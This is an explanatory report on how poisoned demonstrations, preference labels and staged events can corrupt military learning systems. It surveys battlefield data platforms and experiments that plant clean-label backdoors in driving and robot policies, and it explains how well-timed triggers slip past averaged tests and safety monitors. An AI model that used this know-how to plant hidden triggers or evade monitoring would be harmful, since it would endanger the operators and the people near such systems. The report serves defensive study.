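# Poisoned and Deceptive Feedback, Demonstrations and Observed Behaviour in Military Machine Learning

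## How do military machines learn from people?

Autonomous systems are machines that choose their own actions, such as a vehicle that steers itself or a drone that picks its own flight path. Engineers cannot foresee every situation such a machine will meet, so they often let it learn from people. A policy is the rule by which the machine chooses an action in each situation. Software can derive a policy from records of what skilled people did, from people's judgements about which behaviour was better, or from observation of others going about their business.

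A learned policy depends on the records used to train it, and in war an opponent has a reason to manipulate them. The opponent might alter the records, or might stage events so that the machine learns something false from an accurate record. Nearly all the experiments on these dangers are civilian and most took place in simulation, so their relevance to a battlefield has to be inferred.

For example, an unmanned vehicle that carries supplies from a depot to forward units must learn which roads to take and when to stop for people on the road. No simple rule covers either task, because the shortest road may be the most exposed, and a person standing in the road may be a lost child or the bait for an ambush.

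### Copying a demonstrator

Suppose army drivers steer the vehicle along its routes for some weeks. At every instant, the software records the situation (camera images, position, speed) and what the driver did (steering, throttle, brake). Such a record is called a demonstration. Behaviour cloning, the most direct way to use demonstrations, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation, much as other software learns to name the object in a photograph. If the drivers braked for people at a crossing, a policy that predicts well will brake too, but nothing in the method represents why the drivers braked.

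The weakness of this approach has been known for more than a decade. Ordinary prediction assumes that the cases a system meets in use resemble those in its training data. A driving policy breaks that assumption because its own actions determine what it meets next. If the vehicle drifts half a metre towards the verge, the camera shows a view that no good driver produced, so the next prediction is worse and the vehicle drifts further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert met, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T decisions, rather than the Tε one might expect. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred decisions, the bound is ten mistakes per run, compared with a naive expectation of a tenth of a mistake.

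Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the half-trained policy drive. The expert then supplies the right action for each situation the policy reaches, the software adds those corrections to the data, and the policy is trained again. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from the policy's errors within a few steps. The method needs a continuing supply of corrections, so the supply vehicle's training data could keep arriving from the area where an opponent is active.

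Later theory suggested that the problem is worse when actions vary smoothly, as a steering angle does. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed problems in which any smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from expert data makes a larger error in use than on the expert's own runs, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even where the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. In their simulations, a diffusion policy, which generates actions through a learned random process, did better than plain cloning, and committing to four or eight actions at a time did better still. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can also limit the error. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly concludes that low imitation error in current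 robots does not guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot encounters.

An attacker may therefore not have to change a policy much, if a small error early in a run grows by itself. Training data are also likely to be sparsest for the situations where decisions matter most. The supply vehicle might have thousands of records of empty road but only a handful of crowds at checkpoints, so an attacker who corrupts that handful controls much of what the vehicle learns about crowds.

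### Judging instead of showing

Some behaviour is easier to recognise than to perform. A logistics officer who could not steer a vehicle remotely can still watch two clips of it approaching a group of people and pick the better one. That choice is a preference label. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose. Between half an hour and five hours of this work was enough for a system to learn most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks, although people had judged less than 1 per cent of its behaviour.

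So small a number of judgements can go a long way because the software does not merely store them. It fits a reward model to them, i.e. a learned score of how good a behaviour is, and the score then extends to behaviour that nobody has judged. The link between scores and labels is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

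Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two behaviours and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the chance that a person prefers A is 50 per cent. It rises to about 73 per cent if A's reward is higher by 1, and to about 95 per cent if it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the labels as a noisy reflection of an underlying strength that nobody observes directly. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible.

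To account for honest mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people keep making slips even when one clip is plainly better. An opponent's false labels could instead all fall on one kind of situation, such as every clip in which the vehicle stops for a man in uniform. An allowance for random slips does nothing specific to counter such a pattern.

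There are two ways to train a policy from labels. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the policy learns by trial and error to earn a high score from the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence for language models: train on good examples, collect labels and fit the reward model, then search for a policy that earns a high reward. The last stage penalises the policy, with strength β, for straying from a reference policy, normally the one produced by the first stage. This penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only for behaviour similar to what people judged.

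Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the same authors introduced, leaves out the separate reward model. The derivation is short. For any reward r, the best policy π under that penalty has a known form:

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

where s is the situation, a the action, π₀ the reference policy and Z(s) a factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

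r(s,a) = β log [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] + β log Z(s)

An action's reward depends on how much more likely the new policy makes that action than the reference policy did, and on a term, Z(s), that is set only by the situation. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(s) cancels when both actions respond to the same situation. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the labels.

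If the supply vehicle is trained with RLHF, an inspector can examine the reward model by itself, e.g. by checking how it scores a hundred stops at checkpoints. DPO leaves no separate reward model, so the inspector has to compute an implicit reward from the policy and its reference policy. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* that standard DPO covers single decisions in a given situation, so it would suit choosing left or right at a junction better than driving for a whole afternoon. Corrupted labels can reach the policy through either method.

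The US Army has worked on learning from human judgement for some years, mostly using scores rather than comparisons. For *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), a team with several members from the Army Research Laboratory had nine people train a program to play the Atari game Bowling. Each trainer watched the program play for 15 minutes and signalled approval or disapproval, typically about a thousand times. The software had to guess which action a signal referred to, so it attributed each signal to what had happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. A neural network learned to predict the signals, and the program took whichever action the network predicted would get the most approval. Six of the nine trainers produced a program that bowled better than they did.

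Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, a project of Duke University and the Army laboratory, recruited 50 people with no knowledge of the algorithm and let them express approval continuously by moving a mouse. Ten minutes of this feedback raised success rates by up to 30 per cent over reinforcement learning without a human. The system also trained a model to stand in for the person and keep giving scores after the person had left. In *Pref-GUIDE*, a follow-up from Duke University, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the participants' scores and found that the same person often rated similar behaviour quite differently as training went on, apparently because expectations rose. Their method compares only moments within the same five seconds, treats very small differences in score as ties, fits a Bradley-Terry reward model and then combines many people's models by a kind of vote.

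These experiments used games and had no adversary, but two of their findings are relevant to settings with one. Honest scores vary a good deal, which would make dishonest ones somewhat harder to detect. And a stand-in that learns from ten minutes of feedback will keep applying whatever was wrong with that feedback.

### Inferring what people value

The supply vehicle could also learn by watching drivers who are not trying to teach it. If experienced convoy drivers always take the longer road behind the ridge, they presumably value cover over speed, and a machine that infers this can choose well on roads it has never seen. Inverse reinforcement learning uses observed behaviour to infer the goals or values (again called the reward) that would explain it.

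Most versions describe a route by its features, such as the distance driven on paved road, close to buildings or across open ground. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the task is to find the weights. In the maximum-entropy version, which much of the military work uses, a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward:

P(route) ∝ exp(θ · φ(route))

where φ(route) lists the features and θ the weights. Training starts with arbitrary weights, works out what routes they would produce, and compares the average features of those routes with the averages in the observed drives. If real drivers spent 80 per cent of their time near buildings and the current weights yield 50 per cent, the weight on "near buildings" goes up. The process stops when the averages match.

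Matching the averages does not reveal what the drivers wanted, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes all routes equally good, so it is consistent with any drive. Doubling every reward leaves the best route unchanged. Features that occur together cause more trouble in practice. If every sheltered road in the records was also paved, the records cannot show whether the drivers cared about shelter or paving, and the two possibilities imply different rewards for a sheltered dirt track. Preference learning has a milder form of the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards produce identical preferences and an identical best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the situation and not on the action. The maximum-entropy method resolves the ambiguity by choosing, among all the patterns of behaviour that match the averages,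 the one that adds no further preference. This convention is sensible, but it does not recover the missing information.

*Robot navigation from human demonstration* (Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment, 2022), from the Army Research Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University, describes the closest published match to the supply vehicle. It extends a 2018 conference paper. A person drove a small wheeled robot with a joystick, and the software learned weights for features such as road, grass and obstacles. Six drives taught it to keep to the edge of the road, and four taught it "covert" movement close to buildings. On the one test route for covert movement, its path was on average 1.4 metres from the path a human drove, compared with 5.2 metres for a standard planner that accounted only for obstacles. With twelve drives, it learned to leave the road to avoid zones that prior intelligence had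 marked as possibly containing explosives. One of these demonstrations passed below a zone, but under the learned reward a detour above it was equally acceptable. Inferring goals instead of copying actions is attractive because goals can carry over to new places, but a false goal would presumably carry over just as well.

The robot learned road-edge driving at a wooded junction and was then tested in a mock village. Its path was closer to the human's than the standard planner's was at eight of nine test sites, but at the ninth it left the road. The researchers suspect this happened because the road was narrower and had less grass beside it. The failure seems to reflect an ambiguity in the training drives. Grass grew along the road's edge, so a preference for either the edge or the grass could have explained the human's driving.

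In a further trial, a person could take over the robot in the field, demonstrate a better path and hand back control. The software then retrained for at most 30 seconds on all the demonstrations so far. After three demonstrations the robot still strayed onto the grass, and a fourth corrected it. The project aimed to train robots from few examples because soldiers have little time to teach them. But with so few examples, a single demonstration can make up a quarter of the robot's training data for a task. One bad demonstration could therefore have a large effect, though the study did not test this.

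More recent systems apply the same principle with more complex models. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum-entropy learning to train a neural network on expert drives across rough ground. The project, by Carnegie Mellon and the company Field AI, lists defence among its applications. The network predicts a cost and a safe speed for each patch of terrain, and it needs no human annotation. In trials on a real vehicle, filling in unseen parts of the map and allowing for uncertainty cut navigation errors by as much as 80 per cent.

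Wigness and colleagues and Triest and colleagues both assume that the demonstrator drove well. That assumption is reasonable on a test range, but it fails when an opponent influences the driving or what the drivers react to, and the method cannot detect the failure by itself. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author at the US Military Academy, shows how this happens in three standard algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. All three rely on the average features of the observed behaviour, so anyone who influences that behaviour also influences what the algorithms infer.

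### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting what a system learns from. It differs from fooling a system after training, which feeds it a misleading input but leaves its policy unchanged. For example, a false report of explosives on one road would send the Army robot, even if well trained, on a needless detour until somebody corrected the map. Corrupted demonstrations could teach the robot that danger zones are safe to cross, and it would repeat that error on every map until somebody retrained it.

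Poisoning can be indiscriminate or targeted. Indiscriminate poisoning makes a policy worse in general, e.g. a vehicle that brakes late everywhere, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of catching it. Targeted poisoning aims at a particular behaviour, such as halting at one bridge, and may leave the rest of the driving intact. Nika and colleagues define targeted poisoning precisely for preference data. The attacker chooses a target policy and looks for the smallest number of added comparisons that will bring the learner within a set distance of it. The attack budget is the number of records that an attacker can corrupt.

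A backdoor is a learned response that stays hidden until a particular cue, called the trigger, appears. The trigger might be a word in a written instruction or an object in a camera image. A clean-label attack leaves every label or recorded action correct and alters only what accompanies it, such as the image paired with a driver's action. A label flip reverses a preference label, so the worse behaviour is recorded as the better one. Attackers can also add entire comparisons of their own.

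All of these require access to the data at some point between the sensor and the training run, but a staged event does not. Suppose an opponent sends people to stand in the road near a certain village every morning, and the army's drivers sensibly learn to go round by the river. The cameras work and nobody touches the files, but a supply vehicle trained on their driving still learns to take the river road, where the opponent wants it.

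## Who could tamper with this data, and what is known of attempts?

Drivers would create the supply vehicle's records, networks would carry them, contractors might label them, and developers at several companies might use them for training. Russia has published a little about how it organises this kind of work, and Ukraine has published a good deal because it wants companies and allies to build on its data.

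### What the data platforms hold

Much of the Ukrainian material comes from DELTA, the system Ukraine's forces use to share a live map of the battlefield. It carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to the country's Ministry of Defence in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. Troops used it to log 200,218 confirmed drone strikes in June 2026, nearly twice as many as in January.

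In January 2026 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, opened the Brave1 Dataroom, where Ukrainian companies can train and test models on military data. The Dataroom runs on software from the American company Palantir. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes collections of visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Russia's Shahed-type attack drones. The first aim is for interceptor drones to detect and destroy such targets by themselves. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reported that only Ukrainian industry had access, mainly because the data was so sensitive. By June more than 100 companies were using the Dataroom, according to the title of the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

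Avengers Labs, a separate platform, covers the ground as well as the air. It holds about five million video frames, mostly from DELTA, annotated to mark tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, says a detection system trained on these frames finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, but gives no false-alarm rate. Models trained on the same frames also help steer drones. Often an operator picks the target and the drone corrects its own course on the final approach. In another common use, the drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts according to its mission logic.

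Britain became the first foreign partner of Avengers Labs when it signed an agreement with Ukraine in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. Germany had reached a similar agreement on data from DELTA in April (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The first trial the UK government announced, in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, uses Ukrainian data to help turn buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor that protects military bases. A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. It particularly wants technology that works with poor communications or without satellite navigation (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Ukraine releases the data after a delay, removes identifying details and does not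 let the British companies download it.

Private firms sell such material too. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, added more than half a million hours of drone footage from Ukraine to its library, already labelled for training. DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Peter Kant, would not say where the footage came from, so it is not known whether the company bought it. The company also holds a contract worth up to $708 million to label data for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The agency relies on that work for its part of Maven, an American military programme that uses AI to analyse imagery.

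Russia announced its own platform in October 2026. It gives developers of unmanned systems access to an archive of drone video and a standard scheme for classifying what the video shows. *Минобороны запустило сервис для обучения нейросетей военного назначения. Подробности* (Petrov, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, describes the archive as footage of successful strikes from the war in Ukraine. More than 40 organisations have joined, and their results go back into the service, where the military can use them to train its own models. *В Минобороны появился сервис для обучения нейросетей военного назначения* (2026), in the business daily Kommersant, gives much the same account and adds some detail on how the ministry checks what developers upload. Both articles rely on the defence ministry's press service, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

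As far as officials and companies have described it, the platforms' content is mainly labelled imagery. A model trained on it learns to tell a tank from a tractor, but not when to fire, which road to take or how close to pass to a crowd. Corrupted image labels could still affect such choices indirectly, because the supply vehicle has to recognise a person before it can treat them as the drivers did.

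### Strike scores and piloting records

There is little public evidence that any army has fielded a system trained on operators' preferences or piloting records. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes AI that recognises and tracks targets, analyses footage and navigates the last stretch of a flight, but typically does not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging a target. Engineers can build most of these functions from labelled images and conventional control software, without recorded examples of pilots' judgement.

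Some raw material for learning from people exists. The Ukrainian footage shows soldiers jumping aside and drivers swerving to avoid a drone, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. In principle, inverse reinforcement learning could use such clips to infer what the people in them were trying to protect. Since early 2026, crews have also reported drone missions through Mission Control, a module of DELTA, instead of on two paper forms. It logs how units use their drones and with what results. These logs could serve as demonstrations only if they included the pilot's actions moment by moment, and the ministry has not said that they do. Engineers might infer some of the pilot's steering from how the picture moves, but public accounts of these archives do not describe anyone doing so.

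The closest thing to large-scale human feedback is ePoints, Ukraine's scheme for rewarding drone units. A crew that hits a target submits at least two supporting videos (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, 2026). Reviewers then classify each strike as "hit" or "destroyed", and the unit receives points it can exchange for equipment. The reviewers the BBC met for *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* go through thousands of strikes a day. Nearly 95 per cent of drone units take part.

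The points also reflect what commanders value. One of the reviewers told the BBC that capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. In autumn 2025 officials doubled the points for killing or gravely wounding a soldier, and enemy drone pilots are now worth twice as many points as infantrymen. The scheme resembles a reward function in reinforcement learning, except that officials set the values by hand and human crews earn the reward.

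Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in April 2026, in *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment*, that the scoring scheme builds a set of verified combat data in DELTA, and that this data supports the training of AI models. The ministry did not say what the models learn from it. They may learn only to recognise destroyed vehicles. A developer could also train a model to predict which attacks will earn points, and a false verdict would then distort what the model treats as a successful attack as well as what it recognises as a destroyed vehicle. Nothing published so far shows that anyone has trained a model this way.

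### Four routes to the data

Someone who can edit the stored files has the most power to tamper with the data. That person might be an employee, a contractor who labels footage or an intruder on the network, and could change images, labels, recorded steering commands or the selection of records. To do more than general damage, the attacker must also know which records will enter the next training run and what the model will learn from a given change. An insider is more likely to know this than an intruder who has just broken in.

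The safeguards that Ukrainian officials describe are mostly against theft. Foreign and domestic partners send their training code to the platform, where the training happens, and cannot copy the data. UNITED24 Media adds that major firms audit the security every year. The arrangement presumably also gives partners little chance to alter the data, but it leaves them fewer ways to examine it, so they must rely more on Ukraine's checks. The published entry rules for Avengers Labs exclude companies with Russian owners, managers or subsidiaries, companies under sanctions and companies that operate in occupied territory. These rules would not stop a bribed employee of an eligible firm, though the ministry may have other measures that it does not publicise. Customers of Enabled Intelligence cannot trace who held the footage before it was labelled unless the company tells them more than it told DefenseScoop.

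A person who is entitled to give feedback can give false feedback without breaking into the system. The Russian platform depends on contributions from dozens of organisations, and Kommersant reports that the service checks that these are complete and follow the classification scheme. A record can pass both checks and still be false. If there are no further checks, a compromised contractor could upload a thousand images of decoys labelled as guns. Such a contributor has to know what the reviewers will accept and can normally corrupt only its own submissions, so its influence depends on its share of the data. Ten thousand frames would be 0.2 per cent of the collection at Avengers Labs, while one false drive would make up a far larger share of a training set as small as the US Army robot's.

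Uneven data quality makes false contributions harder to notice, because a reviewer who finds a wrong label has little reason to suspect an enemy if honest mistakes are common. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026), developers, drone makers and military insiders repeatedly say that battlefield data varies greatly in quality. One developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by Walrus, considers good labels far more important than a good model.

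An opponent without an account can interfere with the sensors while they record. Suppose that a transmitter near a bridge feeds the supply vehicle false satellite-navigation signals, so that the log places it 200 metres further along the road than it is. The driver steers by eye and crosses safely. The log then pairs correct steering with a wrong position, which has the same form as a clean-label attack but requires no access to the files. A policy that relied on position could then learn to turn at the wrong place. The attacker needs to know roughly where and when the army records, and which sensors the policy will depend on. The method is imprecise, since it affects every receiver in range and can change the driver's actions only by misleading the driver too.

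Chinese companies openly sell equipment that could be used for such tampering. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* lists devices that generate false target signals and simulators that play back an enemy's radar and communications. As a precaution, developers could discard every recording that shows signs of interference, but they would lose some data they want. UNITED24 Media mentions drone behaviour under electronic warfare as one of the examples that military models need.

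An opponent needs no access to act in view of the sensors, and only has to know or guess that somebody is recording and what the software is likely to learn. However, the opponent has no control over the files. The drivers may react in an unexpected way, the reviewers may discard the clip, and the staging has to be repeated often enough to matter. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force used computers to process signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos, a project the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls "easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground". The spoofing misled the Americans about where to strike, but there was no learning system for it to corrupt. This early precedent shows that remote sensors can be easy to deceive, but it leaves open whether the deception would survive in a trained policy.

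Ordinary adaptation can also alter the data. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, said in a Philadelphia Inquirer article that Russian forces had pulled their equipment back from the front because drones were destroying it so quickly, and now relied on small groups of infantry. Footage recorded after that change would presumably show fewer vehicles near the front and more soldiers on foot. Russian commanders had good reasons for the change that were unrelated to training data, but an analyst who saw only the footage could not easily distinguish it from a change staged to mislead.

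### What armed forces say they intend

Chinese military writers treat an enemy's AI itself as a target. An article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), recommends attacking data, algorithms and computing power at the same time, according to a summary by Defense One. Attacks on data include injecting junk data, slipping in corrupted examples and changing how a vehicle appears to radar, heat sensors and cameras. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise that tie up scarce processors.

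The attacks on algorithms include confusing an AI by breaking its "reward" signals, so that it wastes time on fruitless searches. This passage comes closest to describing poisoned feedback, but it is ambiguous. A policy normally needs a reward only while it is learning, so after training there is no reward signal for an enemy to break. The attack would make literal sense against a machine that keeps learning in the field, or one that scores possible plans before choosing among them. "Reward" may also be meant loosely, as any cue that indicates progress towards a goal. A 2024 study by PLA researchers, which Defense One also cites, lists data pollution, "reversal", backdoors and adversarial attacks. "Reversal" could refer to flipped labels or to reverse engineering.

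These texts show that Chinese officers have thought about corrupting what a machine learns from, but not that the PLA can do it. The exercises in the same account involve decoys and false signatures, which deceive a system that has already been trained. At the Zhurihe training grounds, for example, dummy guns drew the fire of a force with AI-assisted targeting. The PLA evidently considers itself exposed as well, because recent guidance covers how its units should collect, label and track data from start to finish.

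The most explicit American proposal is in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), where Major Aaron Conti, a military lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of adversaries' military AI, in peacetime if necessary. The legal basis would be Title 50 of the US Code, under which covert action requires a finding by the president and notification of Congress. Conti writes in a personal capacity, so the article is evidence of a debate rather than a policy.

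Conti ranks the means of access much as the four routes above suggest. A compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme would offer the best chance of success but be the most difficult and risky option. Other ways in include laboratories, academic programmes, procurement contractors and data repositories. Conti's examples mostly concern recognition, such as a drone that misidentifies American vehicles, and none involves preference labels or demonstrations.

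The case for the proposal is that poisoning takes few resources to carry out and many to detect, and that it may work even if the adversary finds out, because commanders who no longer trust their targeting software might go back to slower human decisions. Conti also gives much of the case against it. An adversary might keep using a degraded system, and if that system killed civilians, the United States could take the blame. Other states could retaliate in kind, and American forces are especially vulnerable because they rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. The article cites no experiment on a military model. Its firmest claim about effects is that corrupted data "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification", which is much weaker than the "decisive asymmetric advantage" claimed near the beginning.

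### The record of known cases

Searches of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no confirmed wartime case of an opponent poisoning demonstrations, preference labels or other human feedback. The results were mostly commentary. In *The Data Is the Target* (2026), Bresnick and Probasco argue that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy, and they cite the adoption of such tools by the United States, Russia, China and Israel.

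The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. An attacker would keep a successful operation secret, and a victim who discovered one would have reason to do the same. Some victims would never find out, because a policy that fails after poisoning may look like one that was badly trained. But few fielded systems appear to learn from human feedback, so there may have been little to attack, and the public record is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

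False entries have reached Ukraine's strike database with no known enemy involvement. A review of one brigade's claims reportedly found one casualty entered several times, two assault groups recorded as eliminated when the video showed otherwise, and an undamaged armoured vehicle listed as destroyed. Supervision of the reviewers had weakened at the time. The brigade lost 300 points, and officials restored the checks. If developers had trained a model on those entries before the correction, it would have learned from its own side's false feedback.

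Russian channels have circulated a story that Ukrainian soldiers upload old, fake or AI-generated strike videos to DELTA and spend the points on new weapons. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* identifies the video behind this story as a fabrication that poses as the work of Ukrainian journalists. The video is an attack on the data's reputation and does not show that anyone has tampered with the data.

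## What happens when demonstrations are tampered with?

A policy trained by behaviour cloning learns its task only from demonstrations, so training alone cannot distinguish false demonstrations from honest ones. A few scattered false demonstrations tend to have little effect among the honest ones, but a few that share a distinctive cue can let an attacker control the machine without disrupting its ordinary behaviour.

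### How a false association takes hold

Suppose the supply vehicle's training data include 1,000 similar records of approaching a checkpoint, and the driver brakes in all of them. An attacker alters 50 so that the driver appears to accelerate. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. For a sufficiently flexible policy, the best fit is simply the proportion in the records:

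P(accelerate | checkpoint) = 50/1,000 = 5 per cent

A vehicle that always takes the most probable action would still brake every time. To change that, the attacker would need to corrupt most of the records for that situation. The vehicle would then misbehave at every checkpoint, including those on the test range.

A cue removes this competition between false and honest records. If the 50 altered records also show a particular object beside the road, and no honest record does, the policy can fit both groups perfectly:

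P(accelerate | checkpoint, no object) = 0/950 = 0

P(accelerate | checkpoint, object) = 50/50 = 100 per cent

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes training on tampered demonstrations as learning the original task and the attacker's task together. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls the association between the cue and the attacker's action a shortcut. The cue predicts that action very well, while the model still learns the normal action from the clean examples.

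A careful reviewer may notice this attack because the altered records are wrong. A clean-label attack avoids this problem but is harder to carry out, as *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out. In text, for instance, the cue has to fit in without distorting the meaning.

In a clean-label attack on demonstrations, the attacker adds the cue only to records in which the driver was already accelerating. It is less obvious why this should work, since the open road is enough to explain the acceleration. A simplified policy with two choices, accelerate or not, shows the reason:

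P(accelerate) = σ(f(s) + w·c)

Here f(s) is the evidence for accelerating that the policy draws from the scene, c is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if not, w is the weight on the cue, and σ is the logistic function used earlier for preferences. Training changes w in proportion to the sum of 1 − P(accelerate) over the marked records. Every term in that sum is positive, because the policy is never completely certain, so every marked record increases w. Only a record that paired the cue with another action would decrease it, and the attacker has created none. If the cue later appears at a checkpoint full of people, a large w can outweigh everything else in the scene. The training data contain no example of that conflict, so the policy does not learn from them to give the people more weight than the cue.

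### The racing-game experiment

In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested the clean-label version in a simulated car-racing game. At each step, the policy sees an image of the track and picks one of five actions: gas, brake, left, right or nothing. The demonstrations came from an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. The attacker can edit the dataset but cannot otherwise influence the model or its training.

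The researchers added a small visual mark to some of the images in which the demonstrator pressed the gas, but left every action unchanged. They then measured how often the trained policy chose gas when shown a marked image. A policy trained on clean data chose gas for about 31 per cent of marked images. When the researchers marked 5 per cent of the gas images (2.31 per cent of all the data), the rate averaged 96 per cent over ten training runs. In separate runs that varied the share of gas images marked, the rate reached roughly 100 per cent at a 5 per cent share and stayed there at higher shares.

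In ordinary driving, the poisoned policies scored 839 on average and the clean ones 841, a difference within the margin of error. Scores held up until the researchers had marked 70 to 80 per cent of the gas images, and collapsed when they marked all of them, so an attacker who corrupts too much of the data gives the attack away. Kalra and colleagues attribute the collapse to unstable training once the false association dominates the data. A simpler cause may also have contributed. A policy that has never seen acceleration without the mark has no example of accelerating on an unmarked road.

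A less conspicuous mark gave the attacker 80 per cent control with the same amount of poisoned data, and again the score barely fell. It was somewhat less reliable than the more conspicuous mark, although using more poisoned data made up most of the difference.

The attack did far more damage when the mark was well timed. In a further test, the researchers let the attacker show the mark 100 times. The poisoned policy scored 833 without any marks and 795 with marks at random moments. When the attacker showed the mark only at moments when the policy's confidence in some other action was almost total, the average fell to −4,732. Individual runs varied too widely for the exact figure to mean much, but the direction is clear. Pressing the gas on a straight does no harm, but on a sharp bend it puts the car in situations absent from the demonstrations, where errors compound. With the less conspicuous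 mark, good timing lowered the score from 858 to 577, while random timing lowered it only to 842.

### Good scores and hidden control

Most tests would miss such a backdoor because they do not contain the cue. If the cue appears in a fraction q of test runs, the average score is

average = (1 − q) × (score without cue) + q × (score with cue)

When q is zero, the second term is zero too, however bad the score with the cue is. A few accidental appearances of the cue would not change the average much either. With the scores from the racing game, 833 and −4,732, a well-timed attack in one run out of a thousand would lower the average by less than six points, which is smaller than the standard error of about 13 in the researchers' test of 100 runs.

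Another common check is to hold back some of the demonstrations and see how well the policy predicts them. A policy with a clean-label backdoor can even score better on this check. If the attacker has spread the marked records evenly, some of them will be among those held back, and the shortcut predicts their recorded actions, which are correct.

Safety monitors that run while the robot is working can fail in a different way. Zhang and colleagues distinguish monitors that enforce physical limits, such as those on force or joint position, from monitors that look for unusual scenes. A robot arm that smoothly drops a part stays within its physical limits, and an everyday object on the bench does not make the scene unusual. Similarly, a backdoor could make the supply vehicle turn onto the river road at a legal speed with no obstacle in its way. A monitor would need information about where the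 vehicle should be going to detect the mistake.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and output the robot's movements. Developers usually take an existing base model and fine-tune it (train it further) on demonstrations of their own tasks. Some experiments give the attacker access only to those demonstrations, while others also let the attacker run the training, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

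Li and colleagues corrupted 4 per cent of the demonstrations by placing an object in the scene, adding a phrase to the instruction and replacing the recorded movements with those of another task. Earlier attacks had mostly made robots fail or freeze, but this one was meant to make them complete a task of the attacker's choosing. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, it succeeded in 58.4 per cent of attempts on average across three models. The average fell to 28 per cent on the hardest group of tasks, for which there were few demonstrations. On a physical arm, the attack succeeded in 50 per cent of trials, and the robot completed its ordinary tasks 60 per cent of the time. An attack is also harder to notice when the robot often fails without one.

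The phrase in the instruction gave 67 per cent success in simulation by itself, compared with 46 per cent for the object alone. The lower figure is more relevant to a military setting, because an opponent could leave an object by the road but would find it much harder to insert words into the vehicle's orders. The researchers also chose how long to train each model partly according to how well the backdoor worked, whereas a real victim would choose for other reasons. Beyond a certain point, further training weakened the backdoor, probably because the clean demonstrations came to dominate.

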